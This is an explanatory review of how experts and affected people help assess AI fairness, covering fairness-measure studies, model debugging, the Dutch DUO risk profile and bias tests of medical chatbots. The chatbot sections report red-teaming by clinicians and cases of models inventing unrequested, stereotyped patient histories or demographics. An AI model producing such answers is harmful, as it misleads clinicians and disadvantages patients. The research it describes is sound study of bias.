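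Other researchers explain the measures and let people choose. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) did this with 18 people without AI training and a model that rates credit applicants. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. Each person first explored eight measures on screen, where they could look up the individual applicants behind every percentage, and ranked their top three. They then met in teams to review the measures and agree on a choice.

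Nobody put demographic parity first, although researchers use it more than any other measure. Seven people chose its conditional version, which let them compare applicants with similar jobs or savings. Six chose counterfactual fairness, which requires the decision to stay the same if only the applicant's sex or age changes. Five chose consistency, which requires similar decisions for similar applicants. Two people named a tie. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) describes the same divide in earlier research, where AI experts relied on group measures and other people cared more about individuals.

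An expert should point out that a model can pass the counterfactual test, one of the popular choices, and still refuse far more women than men. In the simple form used here, the test changes only an applicant's recorded sex and leaves all the proxies for sex as they were. One participant noticed that changing an applicant's details made almost no difference, even though there was a clear gap between age groups.

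Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) also let the 26 participants in a follow-up study, *I think this is fair*, decide which traits to check and how large a gap to accept. Participants picked six traits on average, and 15 of the 26 included whether the applicant had given a telephone number, which no discrimination law mentions. Twenty used different fairness measures for different traits. Many invented their own measures, usually by combining two existing ones.

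They also set strict limits, accepting deviations of about 3% to 6% on average for the most common pairings of trait and measure, while the four-fifths rule allows 20%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the rule concerns a ratio. A statistician would have to tell them that checking such limits takes a lot of data. With two groups of 100 people and a selection rate of 50%, an unbiased model would show a gap of more than three percentage points by chance about two times in three.

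### When people disagree

The three teams in the EARN study negotiated in different ways. The first voted to narrow down the options, then split three to three between conditional parity and counterfactual fairness. One member proposed using conditional parity as the main test and counterfactual fairness for anyone who complained, and the others accepted. In the second team, everybody explained their ranking, but nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result, and it eventually combined three measures. Two people dominated the third team's debate, and that team put counterfactual fairness first.

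All three teams reached a compromise, but the researchers had made this likely by requiring everyone to approve the result. Combining fairness measures can also postpone the disagreement, because somebody still has to decide whether to use a model that passes one test and fails the other. The participants were also all potential borrowers, and a team that included the bank's lawyer and its head of lending might have found it harder to agree.

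People negotiating over fairness measures may not understand them. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The participants used a dashboard, designed with the help of recruitment staff, that displayed four fairness measures for a system matching people to vacancies. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the group that fared worst on a trait of their choice. The median score on questions about what the measures meant was 43%, even after participants had used the dashboard. Participants who spent longer on the task were better at finding the disadvantaged group, but those who did well on the questions were not.

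The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers, and among them years of experience made no difference to finding the group. How well people thought they understood depended more on whether charts and statistics looked familiar than on whether they could answer the questions. The data were artificial and each person had a single session of about an hour, so regular users might learn more. Still, the most confident person in a negotiation may be wrong about what a measure means. (It is an easy mistake to make. The paper's own example of a misunderstanding is the belief that a high impact ratio means a fair system, which by its own definition is roughly correct.)

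Verheyden and colleagues suggest giving people a short comprehension check before counting their opinions towards a group decision. This would keep out some errors, but it could also exclude a job seeker who is bad at percentages yet knows how recruiters treat people over 55. It is safer to use the check to find out what needs explaining again, and to let people argue about cases while a statistician works out which fairness measure fits what they say.

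The team can then calculate every measure that someone still supports. If all of them show a disadvantage for the same group, the team can fix the problem without first agreeing on a measure. If they conflict, the team can show its experts which applicants would gain or lose under each one and ask them to choose between those outcomes.

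## Finding biased behaviour in a trained model

A fairness measure can show that a model treats one group worse than another, but only for groups the team thought to compare. It can't show the cause, which the team has to find by debugging the model.

### The debugging loop

To debug a model, a team finds a pattern in its errors, guesses the cause and tests the guess. If the test doesn't support the guess, the team makes another one.

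Balayn (2023), in *On developers' practices for hazard diagnosis in machine learning systems*, gives an example of a cause of bias that is hard to see in the results. A developer building a system to allocate welfare benefits deletes every record with a missing value, a common way to clean data. This removes part of the population from the training data, so the model makes more mistakes about those people. If nobody reviews the model's outputs, some of those people may lose benefits they are owed.

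The team would start with the model's errors and work back to this problem. Suppose its software shows that the model wrongly refuses many applicants who live in hostels. A caseworker might guess that these applicants leave part of the form blank because it asks for a permanent address. The developer can then restore the incomplete records that were deleted, retrain the model and see whether the error rate falls. If it doesn't, the caseworker was wrong or there is a second cause.

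| Step | What software does | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Find a pattern | Groups the errors, or alters cases to see what changes the output | Says which patterns would look odd to anyone in the field |
| Guess the cause | Shows which inputs affect the output | Suggests what could have produced the pattern |
| Test the guess | Retrains the model, or changes one thing and runs it again | Judges whether the confirmed cause is a legitimate one |

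### A pneumonia model that doctors could read

Experts can find biased behaviour fastest when they can read the model directly. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another model consisted of readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

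The doctors on the project knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could explain the rule. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. The rule summarised the records correctly, and a test on other patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed it, because those patients had received the same care. But the score would have caused harm if a hospital had used it to send people with asthma home.

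The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues recounted the case in 2015. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and the researchers decided against using it, mainly because it might contain similar mistakes that nobody could see. Caruana and his colleagues then built a readable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones on this task. At its core is a sum with a separate term for each input:

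log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(blood pressure) + …

Here *p* is the predicted chance of death, *b* is a constant, and each *f* is a number or a curve that a doctor can look at on its own. If the term for asthma were −0.7, having asthma would halve the predicted odds of death. A doctor who sees the minus sign knows something is wrong, and the developers can then edit the term.

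This works only if the inputs mean something to the expert. A doctor can judge a term for asthma but not one for the brightness of a single pixel. Experts can also misjudge a term. Kidney specialists found the race term in their formulas reasonable for years, and a doctor might reject a real effect because it isn't in the textbooks. A surprising term should therefore lead to a test, such as checking where hospitals treated the patients with asthma.

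### Explanations and unknown shortcuts

For models that nobody can read, developers use separate software to explain the outputs. The most familiar kind of explanation is a heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. Other methods test whether a concept that the user names, such as stripes, affects the model, or list the training images that influenced a prediction most. (Some hospitals also show explanations to clinicians while they treat patients, which is a different use.)

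Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether post hoc explanations reveal a model's shortcuts. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a mark (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the mark, they added it to other images and counted how many switched to the marked class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did, whichever mark was added.

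When the researchers knew which mark to look for, heat maps and concept tests could confirm that a model relied on a tag or stripes, though both methods did worse when the mark was blur. A developer who doesn't know about the mark will mostly look at ordinary images without it, and on those images none of the methods reliably distinguished faulty models from normal ones. Heat maps also highlighted the mark in models that didn't use it.

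The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. None of the explanations helped the unwarned group. In the warned group, only the concept test helped, and only when the marks were visible.

Probably few of these people were experts on the images, and a radiologist who knows that hospitals tag their films might do better. But her advantage would come from already suspecting tags, and she would have no similar reason to suspect blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the conclusion. It proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on the same scale and argues that some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still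 has to notice it.

### Changing skin images until the classifier changes its answer

In dermatology, heat maps have the further problem that they show only where the evidence is, and a mole's colour, texture and pattern all occupy the same patch of skin. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual images instead. They trained a generator, a program that produces images, to alter a photograph of a mole until a classifier's output changed, then asked dermatologists how the altered image differed from the original. The final version of the paper appeared in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

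The generator *G* takes an image *x* and a target score *c*, and produces an altered image *x*′ = *G*(*x*, *c*). Besides making *x*′ look like a real photograph, training pushes it to meet two conditions:

*f*(*x*′) ≈ *c* and *G*(*x*′, *f*(*x*)) ≈ *x*

The classifier *f* must give the altered image roughly the target score, and the generator must be able to turn that image back into the original. The second condition discourages unnecessary changes.

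DeGrave and colleagues examined five classifiers designed to distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that look like it. DeepDerm is a reproduction of a well-known academic model, and ModelDerm is an academic model from 2018 whose later version was approved in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps. The fifth is a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 competition.

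The generator made two versions of each original photograph, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. Two board-certified dermatologists independently compared the versions without knowing which was which. They described the differences in their own words for the first hundred pairs. The team then grouped these descriptions into a list for the dermatologists to choose from, though they could still add new ones. Each dermatologist saw 192 pairs per classifier, or 960 in all. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the work took each of them about 24 hours.

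Many of their findings were reassuring. Darker lesions were the most common difference for every classifier, and almost always pushed the score towards melanoma, as they would a dermatologist's judgement. Some classifiers also responded to the number of colours in a lesion or to irregular networks of pigment.

The classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hairs, brown spots and fine grooves, and to how pink the whole picture was. The effects of these features varied between classifiers, but in ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin consistently raised the score for melanoma. This effect was strongest in the competition model, whose training images showed only light skin.

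To check the dermatologists' findings, the researchers shifted the colours of all 20,260 images in one dataset and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's score for melanoma and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The largest average change was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to reverse some diagnoses. They tested only colour this way because no reliable method exists for adding grooves or a pigment network to an image without changing anything else.

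The finding about dark skin is less certain than the one about pinkness because the generator may have mixed up skin tone with poor lighting, and the images can't show which one the classifier uses. Relying on either could harm patients with dark skin, since camera makers have often tuned colour for light skin. All five classifiers did poorly on a separate set of 282 images with varied skin tones, but that set also contained rare conditions.

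Agreement with experts was a poor guide to accuracy. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most often about which image looked more malignant, but other classifiers made better predictions. The dermatologists could record only differences they noticed and could describe. If a classifier relied on a faint texture with no medical meaning, they may have looked at it without recording it.

### A panel with social scientists

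In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google (2023) gave similar images to a more varied panel, which included engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist (an ophthalmologist for eye images, a radiologist for chest X-rays). The generator changed one feature at a time, and the software selected the features that most often moved the classifier's prediction by more than 0.15. The study covered eight tasks, including detecting cataracts, predicting a patient's blood sugar from a photograph of the eye and predicting race from an X-ray.

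One classifier predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the eye. Thicker eyeliner made it more likely to predict low haemoglobin. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a proxy for sex. Such a classifier could miss anaemia in a woman who doesn't wear make-up.

Explaining another finding required knowledge of how a clinic worked. A pale ring around the iris, which is common in older people, lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from an eye-screening programme for people with diabetes. The panel pointed out that the programme referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were unusually healthy.

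The panel's general knowledge could also mislead it. The model that predicted race was less likely to predict that a patient was Black when the collarbones sat higher in the X-ray. The panel would have expected the opposite, because collarbones look higher in X-rays taken at the bedside and Black patients in the United States are in hospital more often. The dataset may explain the result, since white patients made up a larger share of its bedside images than of its other images. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) later reported in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* that the team checked these proportions and found that they matched the direction of the effect.

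The panel sorted its findings into known associations, associations mentioned in the literature that need more statistical work, possible discoveries, and likely bias. These categories help avoid treating every surprise as an error. But the panel, which had one clinician for each type of image, reached its interpretations by discussion, so a confident member could have swayed the others. The two dermatologists, by contrast, worked separately and didn't know which image was which. The panel also saw some changes that nobody could describe or explain.

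### Hiding the part that should matter

Experts can test for shortcuts without guessing what they are if they know which part of an image should contain the evidence. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) blacked out the lungs in chest X-rays and trained models on what was left. These models should have failed, but their AUC was at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60 respectively. Models trained on whole X-rays also did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone.

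The same test gave a different result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc at the back of the eye. Without the disc, models did little better than guessing, or worse, so the test evidently doesn't always find a shortcut.

But a good score on X-rays with the lungs blacked out isn't always suspicious, because fluid can show at the edge of the blacked-out area and an enlarged heart lies partly outside the lungs. Sourget and colleagues therefore also asked a radiology resident to diagnose 75 X-rays, most of them partly blacked out. If a doctor can still see the disease, the model's answer may be based on real signs of it.

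Once an expert has recognised a shortcut, software can help to find the other images that contain it. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use the example of sticking plasters, which appear mostly beside harmless moles in some collections, so that a model may treat a plaster as a sign of health. Their software first picks out images that the model processes in an unusual way, and people decide whether these have an irrelevant feature in common. It then compares the model's internal numbers for images with and without the plaster, and computes a direction *h* that separates the two. Any other image gets the score

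*s* = *h* · *a*

where *a* is the list of internal numbers for that image. People check the images with the highest scores and correct the labels, and the software computes *h* again. This saves a dermatologist from searching thousands of photographs for plasters. But a single direction can cover two things at once, and Pahde and colleagues warn that a model may mix the colours of a suspicious mole with natural skin tone. A developer who removed that direction could remove useful medical evidence too.

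### Searching for groups with many errors

All these methods start from some idea of what matters in the data, whereas slice discovery starts from the model's errors. Software searches the data for subgroups, called slices, of similar cases that the model often gets wrong. A person then describes what the cases in each slice have in common.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people describe the slices correctly. They ran two slice discovery programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, on a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. Fifteen computer science students each looked at twelve sets of 20 images and wrote down where they thought the model did badly. Some sets were random samples of the model's errors, but the students didn't know which.

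The researchers then collected new images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that type of object. They could test 136 of the 180 descriptions this way:

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
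| All | 51% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Descriptions that fitted more of the images in a slice were no more likely to be correct. Even those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were right only 60% of the time, about the same rate as for the two programs overall.

A convincing slice can mislead. Suppose a model misses 10% of stop signs in every kind of weather, including 100 of the 1,000 in the test data that were photographed in snow. If the software collects 20 of those misses into a slice, people would probably conclude that the model has trouble with snow. They would have to look at the 900 signs in snow that it detected to find out that it doesn't.

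People also found patterns in the random sets. On average, they wrote a description that they thought fitted 8.8 of the 20 images. The instructions required them to write something, but experts on a panel may feel the same pressure. A team can measure this tendency by mixing random sets in with the real ones and counting how often its experts report a pattern in them.

Three students described each slice. For the slices from the two programs, all three gave the same description only a quarter of the time, and they gave three different ones 30% of the time. This disagreement can be useful, because three guesses are better than one if the team tests them all. Johnson and colleagues also suggest that software should show people examples that contradict their guess, whereas most existing tools look for more examples that support it.

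The students knew machine learning and needed no special knowledge to understand the photographs. A doctor looking at slices of X-rays would recognise more, but could also see more connections that aren't real. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### The Dutch student grant profile

Even when nobody has recorded people's ethnicity, software can also look for groups that a system treats differently. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation, tried this on a risk profile from DUO, the government agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and between 2012 and 2023 DUO used the profile to help choose whose address to check.

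The profile was a simple points system with three inputs, which gave students more points if they were young, in vocational education or living close to their parents. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), it drew on the "experience" of DUO's investigators, so experts also built their own assumptions into the system. Officials visited almost 27,000 students and accused almost 10,000 of them of fraud.

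Journalists discovered the problem in 2023 without a statistical tool. They spoke to 32 lawyers who had defended accused students, and learned that 97% of their 376 cases involved students from ethnic minorities. Students who hire a lawyer aren't a random sample, but a figure that high was a good reason to investigate. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that DUO had never evaluated how the profile worked. National statistics on students' origins later suggested that the bias was stronger than the first investigation had found, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The government apologised and set aside €61 million for compensation.

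Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, then tested whether clustering could have found the bias without data on ethnicity. European privacy law restricts collecting such data, so other auditors will often lack it. Their clustering tool starts with all the students in one group. It repeatedly takes the group whose risk ratings vary most and splits it in two, putting together students with similar education, age and distance from their parents.

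A search for the group that differs most will always find one, even if the differences are due to chance. The researchers therefore formed the groups on 80% of the data and tested the differences on the other 20%, with a correction for making several comparisons. For 214,599 students in 2014, the tool found three groups:

| Group | Students | Rated high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background | Typical students |
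|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | At university, living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Often in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Often in vocational education, living near their parents |

The third group made up 16% of the students but about 41% of those the profile rated high-risk. The shares in the fourth column come from national statistics, which the researchers used only afterwards, to check the result.

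This is less impressive than it looks, because the tool grouped students by the same three inputs that the profile used to score them. It was bound to find the students with the most points, and anyone could have identified them by reading the rules. The hard part was realising that these students often had parents from outside Europe. National statistics revealed this here, but without them it would have taken someone who knew the students, such as a teacher at a vocational college.

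The tool would also have missed small groups. Every group had to contain at least 5,000 students, so a minority of 3,000 could not have formed its own. The tool compared how often the profile rated students high-risk rather than how often the profile was wrong, because DUO had checked the facts for only 3,179 students.

Holstege and colleagues stress that clusters can't establish discrimination and recommend that human experts deliberate on them, although their study doesn't include that step. European law permits a neutral rule with unequal effects if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. An investigator could say whether living near one's parents predicts fraud, and a student adviser might know innocent reasons for living there, such as caring for a relative. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) also counts vocational students among those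 the profile wrongly singled out, and an audit that considered only ethnicity could overlook them.

Algorithm Audit also organised this kind of deliberation for a system that chooses which welfare recipients to re-examine. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, a commission judged whether each variable was suitable for profiling. It also decided that officials must be able to explain why they selected someone, and that the machine learning method was too complex for them to do so.

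In April 2026, Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* described new advice from the Dutch human rights institute, which wants every such analysis to involve at least a lawyer, a domain expert and a data scientist. According to Cursor's *State Commission*, a state commission found that DUO had not looked hard enough for alternatives to its profile. The commission goes further than the institute and wants the government to give up data-driven profiling altogether, which a panel that may only accept or reject variables could not recommend.

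## Testing text and image generators with experts and affected users

A loan model gives each applicant a yes or a no, so a bank can count its mistakes in every group. A chatbot answers a question about heart disease in several paragraphs, which may be factually correct but still leave out the symptoms women have or agree with a prejudice in the question. *Dr. Bias* (2025) also found that chatbots gave Indigenous and intersex patients advice that was harder to read. No single error rate covers all these problems, and someone has to define a biased answer before anyone can count biased answers.

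Testers usually start by writing questions that are likely to expose bias and varying the person described in them. People then rate the answers against a rubric, a written list of what to look for. The testers measure how well the raters agree and look into the cases where they disagree.

### The EquityMedQA questions

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) applied all these steps to Med-PaLM 2, Google's language model for answering medical questions. The model is now old, but the method works for any chatbot.

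They wrote the rubric with a panel of nine experts in fields such as law, housing, education and medicine, and tested it with physicians. The rubric lists six kinds of bias. An answer can be wrong for some groups, leave out their experiences, or stereotype them. It can ignore causes outside a patient's control, such as poor access to cancer screening. It can also accept a prejudiced premise, or make some people less likely to get care or information. The researchers added the item on premises after reviewing Med-PaLM 2's failures.

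They then assembled seven sets of questions, which they called EquityMedQA:

| Set | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| OMAQ | 182 | Hostile or prejudiced questions, often with typing errors |
| EHAI | 300 | Well-meant questions on topics with known health gaps in the United States |
| FBRT-Manual | 150 | Questions people wrote after studying answers that physicians had flagged |
| FBRT-LLM | 3,558 (661 rated) | Med-PaLM 2's own variations on the questions behind those flagged answers |
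| TRINDS | 106 | Questions about tropical diseases, many set in a named place |
| CC-Manual | 123 pairs | Pairs written by people that differ in a detail such as race or location |
| CC-LLM | 200 pairs | Similar pairs that Med-PaLM 2 generated |

For the pairs, raters had to say whether the ideal answers should differ. A white woman and a Black man who ask about their risk of breast cancer need different answers, but the formula for kidney function should be the same for both. A test that counts every difference as bias would penalise a model for medically correct differences, and would miss a model that wrongly gives everyone the same advice. Specialists in health equity said more often than physicians that the ideal answers should differ.

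The equity specialists reported bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions, compared with 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions. Questions that Med-PaLM 2 generated tended to expose less bias than questions people wrote.

### How three groups rated the same answers

The researchers paid 282 raters, of whom 11 were physicians and 9 were health equity experts, who study unfair differences in health. The other 262 were consumers, members of the American public without training in either field. All three groups rated answers to a mixture of ordinary and hostile questions, with about three raters from each group per answer. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the detailed results:

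| Raters | Ratings that reported bias | Answers a majority flagged, out of 238 | Pairs of ratings that agreed | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 4 | 87% | 0.09 |
| Health equity experts | 22% | 19 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Consumers | 43% | 50 | 52% | 0.02 |

The physicians seem to agree well until one allows for chance, which is what Krippendorff's alpha does:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

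An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Two physicians who each reported bias at random in 8% of cases would disagree about 15% of the time (2 × 0.08 × 0.92). The real physicians disagreed 13% of the time, which gives an alpha of about 0.1. They agreed mainly because they nearly always answered "no bias", and they rarely picked out the same answers as biased. (The paper reports another measure, Randolph's kappa, from which the shares of agreeing pairs in the table follow. Its figure for consumers, 0.52, fits their other results only if it is the plain share of pairs that agreed.)

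Among consumers, people aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings and people over 65 in 22%. Black consumers reported it in 59% and white consumers in 37%. A company could therefore get far fewer reports of bias for the same chatbot by recruiting older raters. Consumers may notice things that professionals overlook, or they may report bias to be safe when they can't judge the medical content. Some raters may also have marked answers as biased because the answers were bad. The study can't separate these explanations.

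The professionals missed errors too. The researchers also used nine questions from an earlier study, which four physicians had written to test for medical myths about race. One of Med-PaLM 2's answers included the claim that Black people have thicker skin than white people, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Most raters accepted answers that recommended kidney formulas with the race term, though specialists had already advised laboratories to drop that term. Tiredness may be part of the reason, since the typical rating took a little over a minute and one physician did 3,006 of them.

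Equity experts and physicians reported bias about equally often across the EquityMedQA sets as a whole. The equity experts found more inaccuracies and omissions in answers about American health gaps, while the physicians found more bias in answers to ordinary questions.

A majority vote would have overruled the two raters who were right about skin. It is safer to send every flagged answer, with the rater's reason, to a specialist in its subject, in this case a dermatologist. If raters keep disagreeing about the same rubric item, the rubric may be flawed. Pfohl and colleagues split one item in two after early trials because it did not separate inaccurate answers from answers that left people out.

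### Clinicians who try to provoke bias

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail, to find its weaknesses before they do harm. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) had 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals red team ChatGPT with realistic medical requests. Six reviewers with medical training checked the answers. The 376 requests went to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 with and without internet access and, later, GPT-4o.

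The reviewers judged 303 of the 1,504 answers inappropriate, 101 of them at least partly because of bias. GPT-3.5 gave 30 biased answers and GPT-4o gave 29, so the newer model was hardly better on bias. Of the 376 requests, 81 got an acceptable answer from GPT-3.5 and an inappropriate one from at least one later model. Teams therefore need to repeat these tests after every update. The participants were trying to cause failures, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary users would get a biased answer.

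In one exchange, a user asked for a medical note about a young woman who had just arrived from China and told the chatbot to fill in the blanks. It made her a computer programmer who lived with a cousin. A reviewer compared this note with the answers to similar requests, in which the white patient was a teacher who enjoyed gardening and had a supportive family, while the Black patient was divorced, lived alone and had strained relationships with relatives. A doctor who saw only one of these notes might find it harmless. The reviewer also pointed out that there was no reason to invent a social history, because nobody had asked for one.

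In a 2025 study listed by Stanford Health Care, specialists in LGBTQIA+ health helped write 38 prompts, in pairs with and without a mention of the patient's identity. The study tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and a version of GPT-4 that Stanford runs for its own staff.

### Changing the patient and keeping the illness

Researchers can automate part of this work by giving a model the same case many times and changing only the patient's background, much as others have altered photographs to test image classifiers. In a study described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), nine language models each judged 1,000 emergency cases with 32 different patient backgrounds, producing more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models were more likely to recommend scans such as MRI for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income patients. According to *AI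 health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models suggested mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ patients than for other groups, without support from medical guidelines.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) tested 17 models on cases of patients in pain, varying the patients' race and sex, and found almost no significant differences. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and versions of Llama and Qwen. None of the main study's 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient was significant after correction for the number of tests. On the 50 cases that a clinician had written, the average pain rating never differed by more than 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. When the researchers applied the correction to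 each model separately, six differences remained, all in favour of Black patients.

These results can both be right, because the tests covered different decisions and different groups. Young and Matthews looked only at race and sex. Their review of earlier work includes an emergency-care study in which homelessness, drug use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority but race did not. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race while paying less attention to homelessness. The models in the November test were also newer, though they didn't include the strongest ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered, which could behave differently.

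The study also shows auditors how to avoid mistakes, such as confusing randomness with bias. Language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers can change even when the question doesn't. One model, Ministral 3, switched its decision about strong opioids in 17% of cases when it got exactly the same question twice, and in 19% when the patient's stated race or sex changed. Reporting only the second figure would make it look like strong evidence of bias.

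Names can mislead in a similar way. In a smaller first study, the model Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than white men's when only a name indicated who the patient was. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker, and it almost disappeared with the other, Todd Walsh. If the researchers had used only one name per group, they might have reported the effect of that name as a racial difference.

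The wording of a case can also hide bias. In a pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time, so they could show no difference between groups. The researchers removed the rating, but a clinician might have warned them earlier that a doctor's judgement matters most when the patient's report doesn't settle the question.

The findings on opioids are less certain than those on pain ratings. The first study used only six cases, which no clinician had reviewed, and its results couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model may matter more to patients than these differences. One model gave the same white man the higher opioid dose in 6% of its answers, while another did so in 93%.

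People who know the health system also have to decide which traits to vary. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, and varied patients' health insurance and education as well as their sex, ethnicity and income. Qwen assessed women as needing less pain medication and recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients.

Tests that state a patient's identity can miss bias that depends on how the patient writes. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that clinical models became less accurate when patients told the story in their own voice, even though the text didn't mention race or income. Researchers featured in MIT News in 2025 found that typing errors and colourful language could change a model's advice. A community health worker who reads patients' messages every day could supply more realistic examples than a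 researcher who inserts "Hispanic" into a textbook case.

Models may also add an identity that nobody stated. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) tested 47 models on medical questions with one added sentence meant to promote equity. Given that sentence, large open models such as Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 invented a trait for the patient in about 26% of cases. In a small share of cases, this turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

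### Audits by the people who use the systems

Users often find biased results during ordinary use, compare them with other people's and work out together what is going wrong. In 2021 Hong Shen and colleagues named this "everyday auditing". Companies have tried to use it. Twitter, for example, invited the public that year to look for biases in the program that cropped users' photographs.

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website that helps people audit Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. They began by watching 11 people try the program. All 11 had trouble explaining what was wrong with an image, even when they sensed a problem. One compared pictures of "rich people" and "poor people" and saw that the poor people all dressed alike, but couldn't say why this was a problem. Most drew on their own lives only after the researchers told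 them to, and then they noticed more. Examples helped people get started, but some then tried little beyond them.

WeAudit therefore shows the images generated from two descriptions side by side, such as a politician giving a speech and a politician's secretary giving one. In the report form, users describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like with the problem fixed. Developers may never carry out the suggested fix, but it helps them understand the complaint. Users can also mark a report as relevant to their own identity.

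Forty-five people used the site over three weeks, and ten people who work on such products in industry evaluated the results. These ten found the reports useful and could imagine using the tool in their own work. The study had no comparison group of expert auditors, and it doesn't show that any developer corrected a generator afterwards.

Developers worry about how to check such reports, because there are no established correct answers to compare them with. A complaint that only one person makes may be a mistake, or it may come from the only user from a small group. WeAudit asks other users whether they can understand why the reporter finds the image harmful. They can say yes without being offended themselves, so a complaint can be kept even if most users don't share it.

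Disabled people have found biases that experts overlooked. In a study by Mack and others, cited by Deng and colleagues, people with disabilities reviewed generated images and noticed that the programs mostly showed disabled people in wheelchairs, and as sad, lonely and inactive. An auditor who counted how many images included a disabled person could have missed this, because the problem was how the images portrayed them.

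Users also miss some problems. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain sees only one answer, and can't know that it would have recommended a scan to a richer patient. That difference only showed up across thousands of repeated cases. Users can't be expected to know that a kidney formula is out of date, either. User audits work best for stereotypes and omissions that people can recognise from experience, while finding medical errors and small differences in treatment requires specialists and large tests.

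### Language models as raters

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many developers now use one language model to rate another's answers. Software can also help people without replacing them. In *Vipera* (2025), a language model suggests what to look at next while a person audits an image generator.

The case for fully replacing human raters with models rests on studies of how often the two agree. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time about which chatbot answer was better. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) refers to medical studies in which model raters agreed well with physicians and were sometimes more consistent than individual people. These studies mostly concern preference, correctness or completeness, so their results may not carry over to bias.

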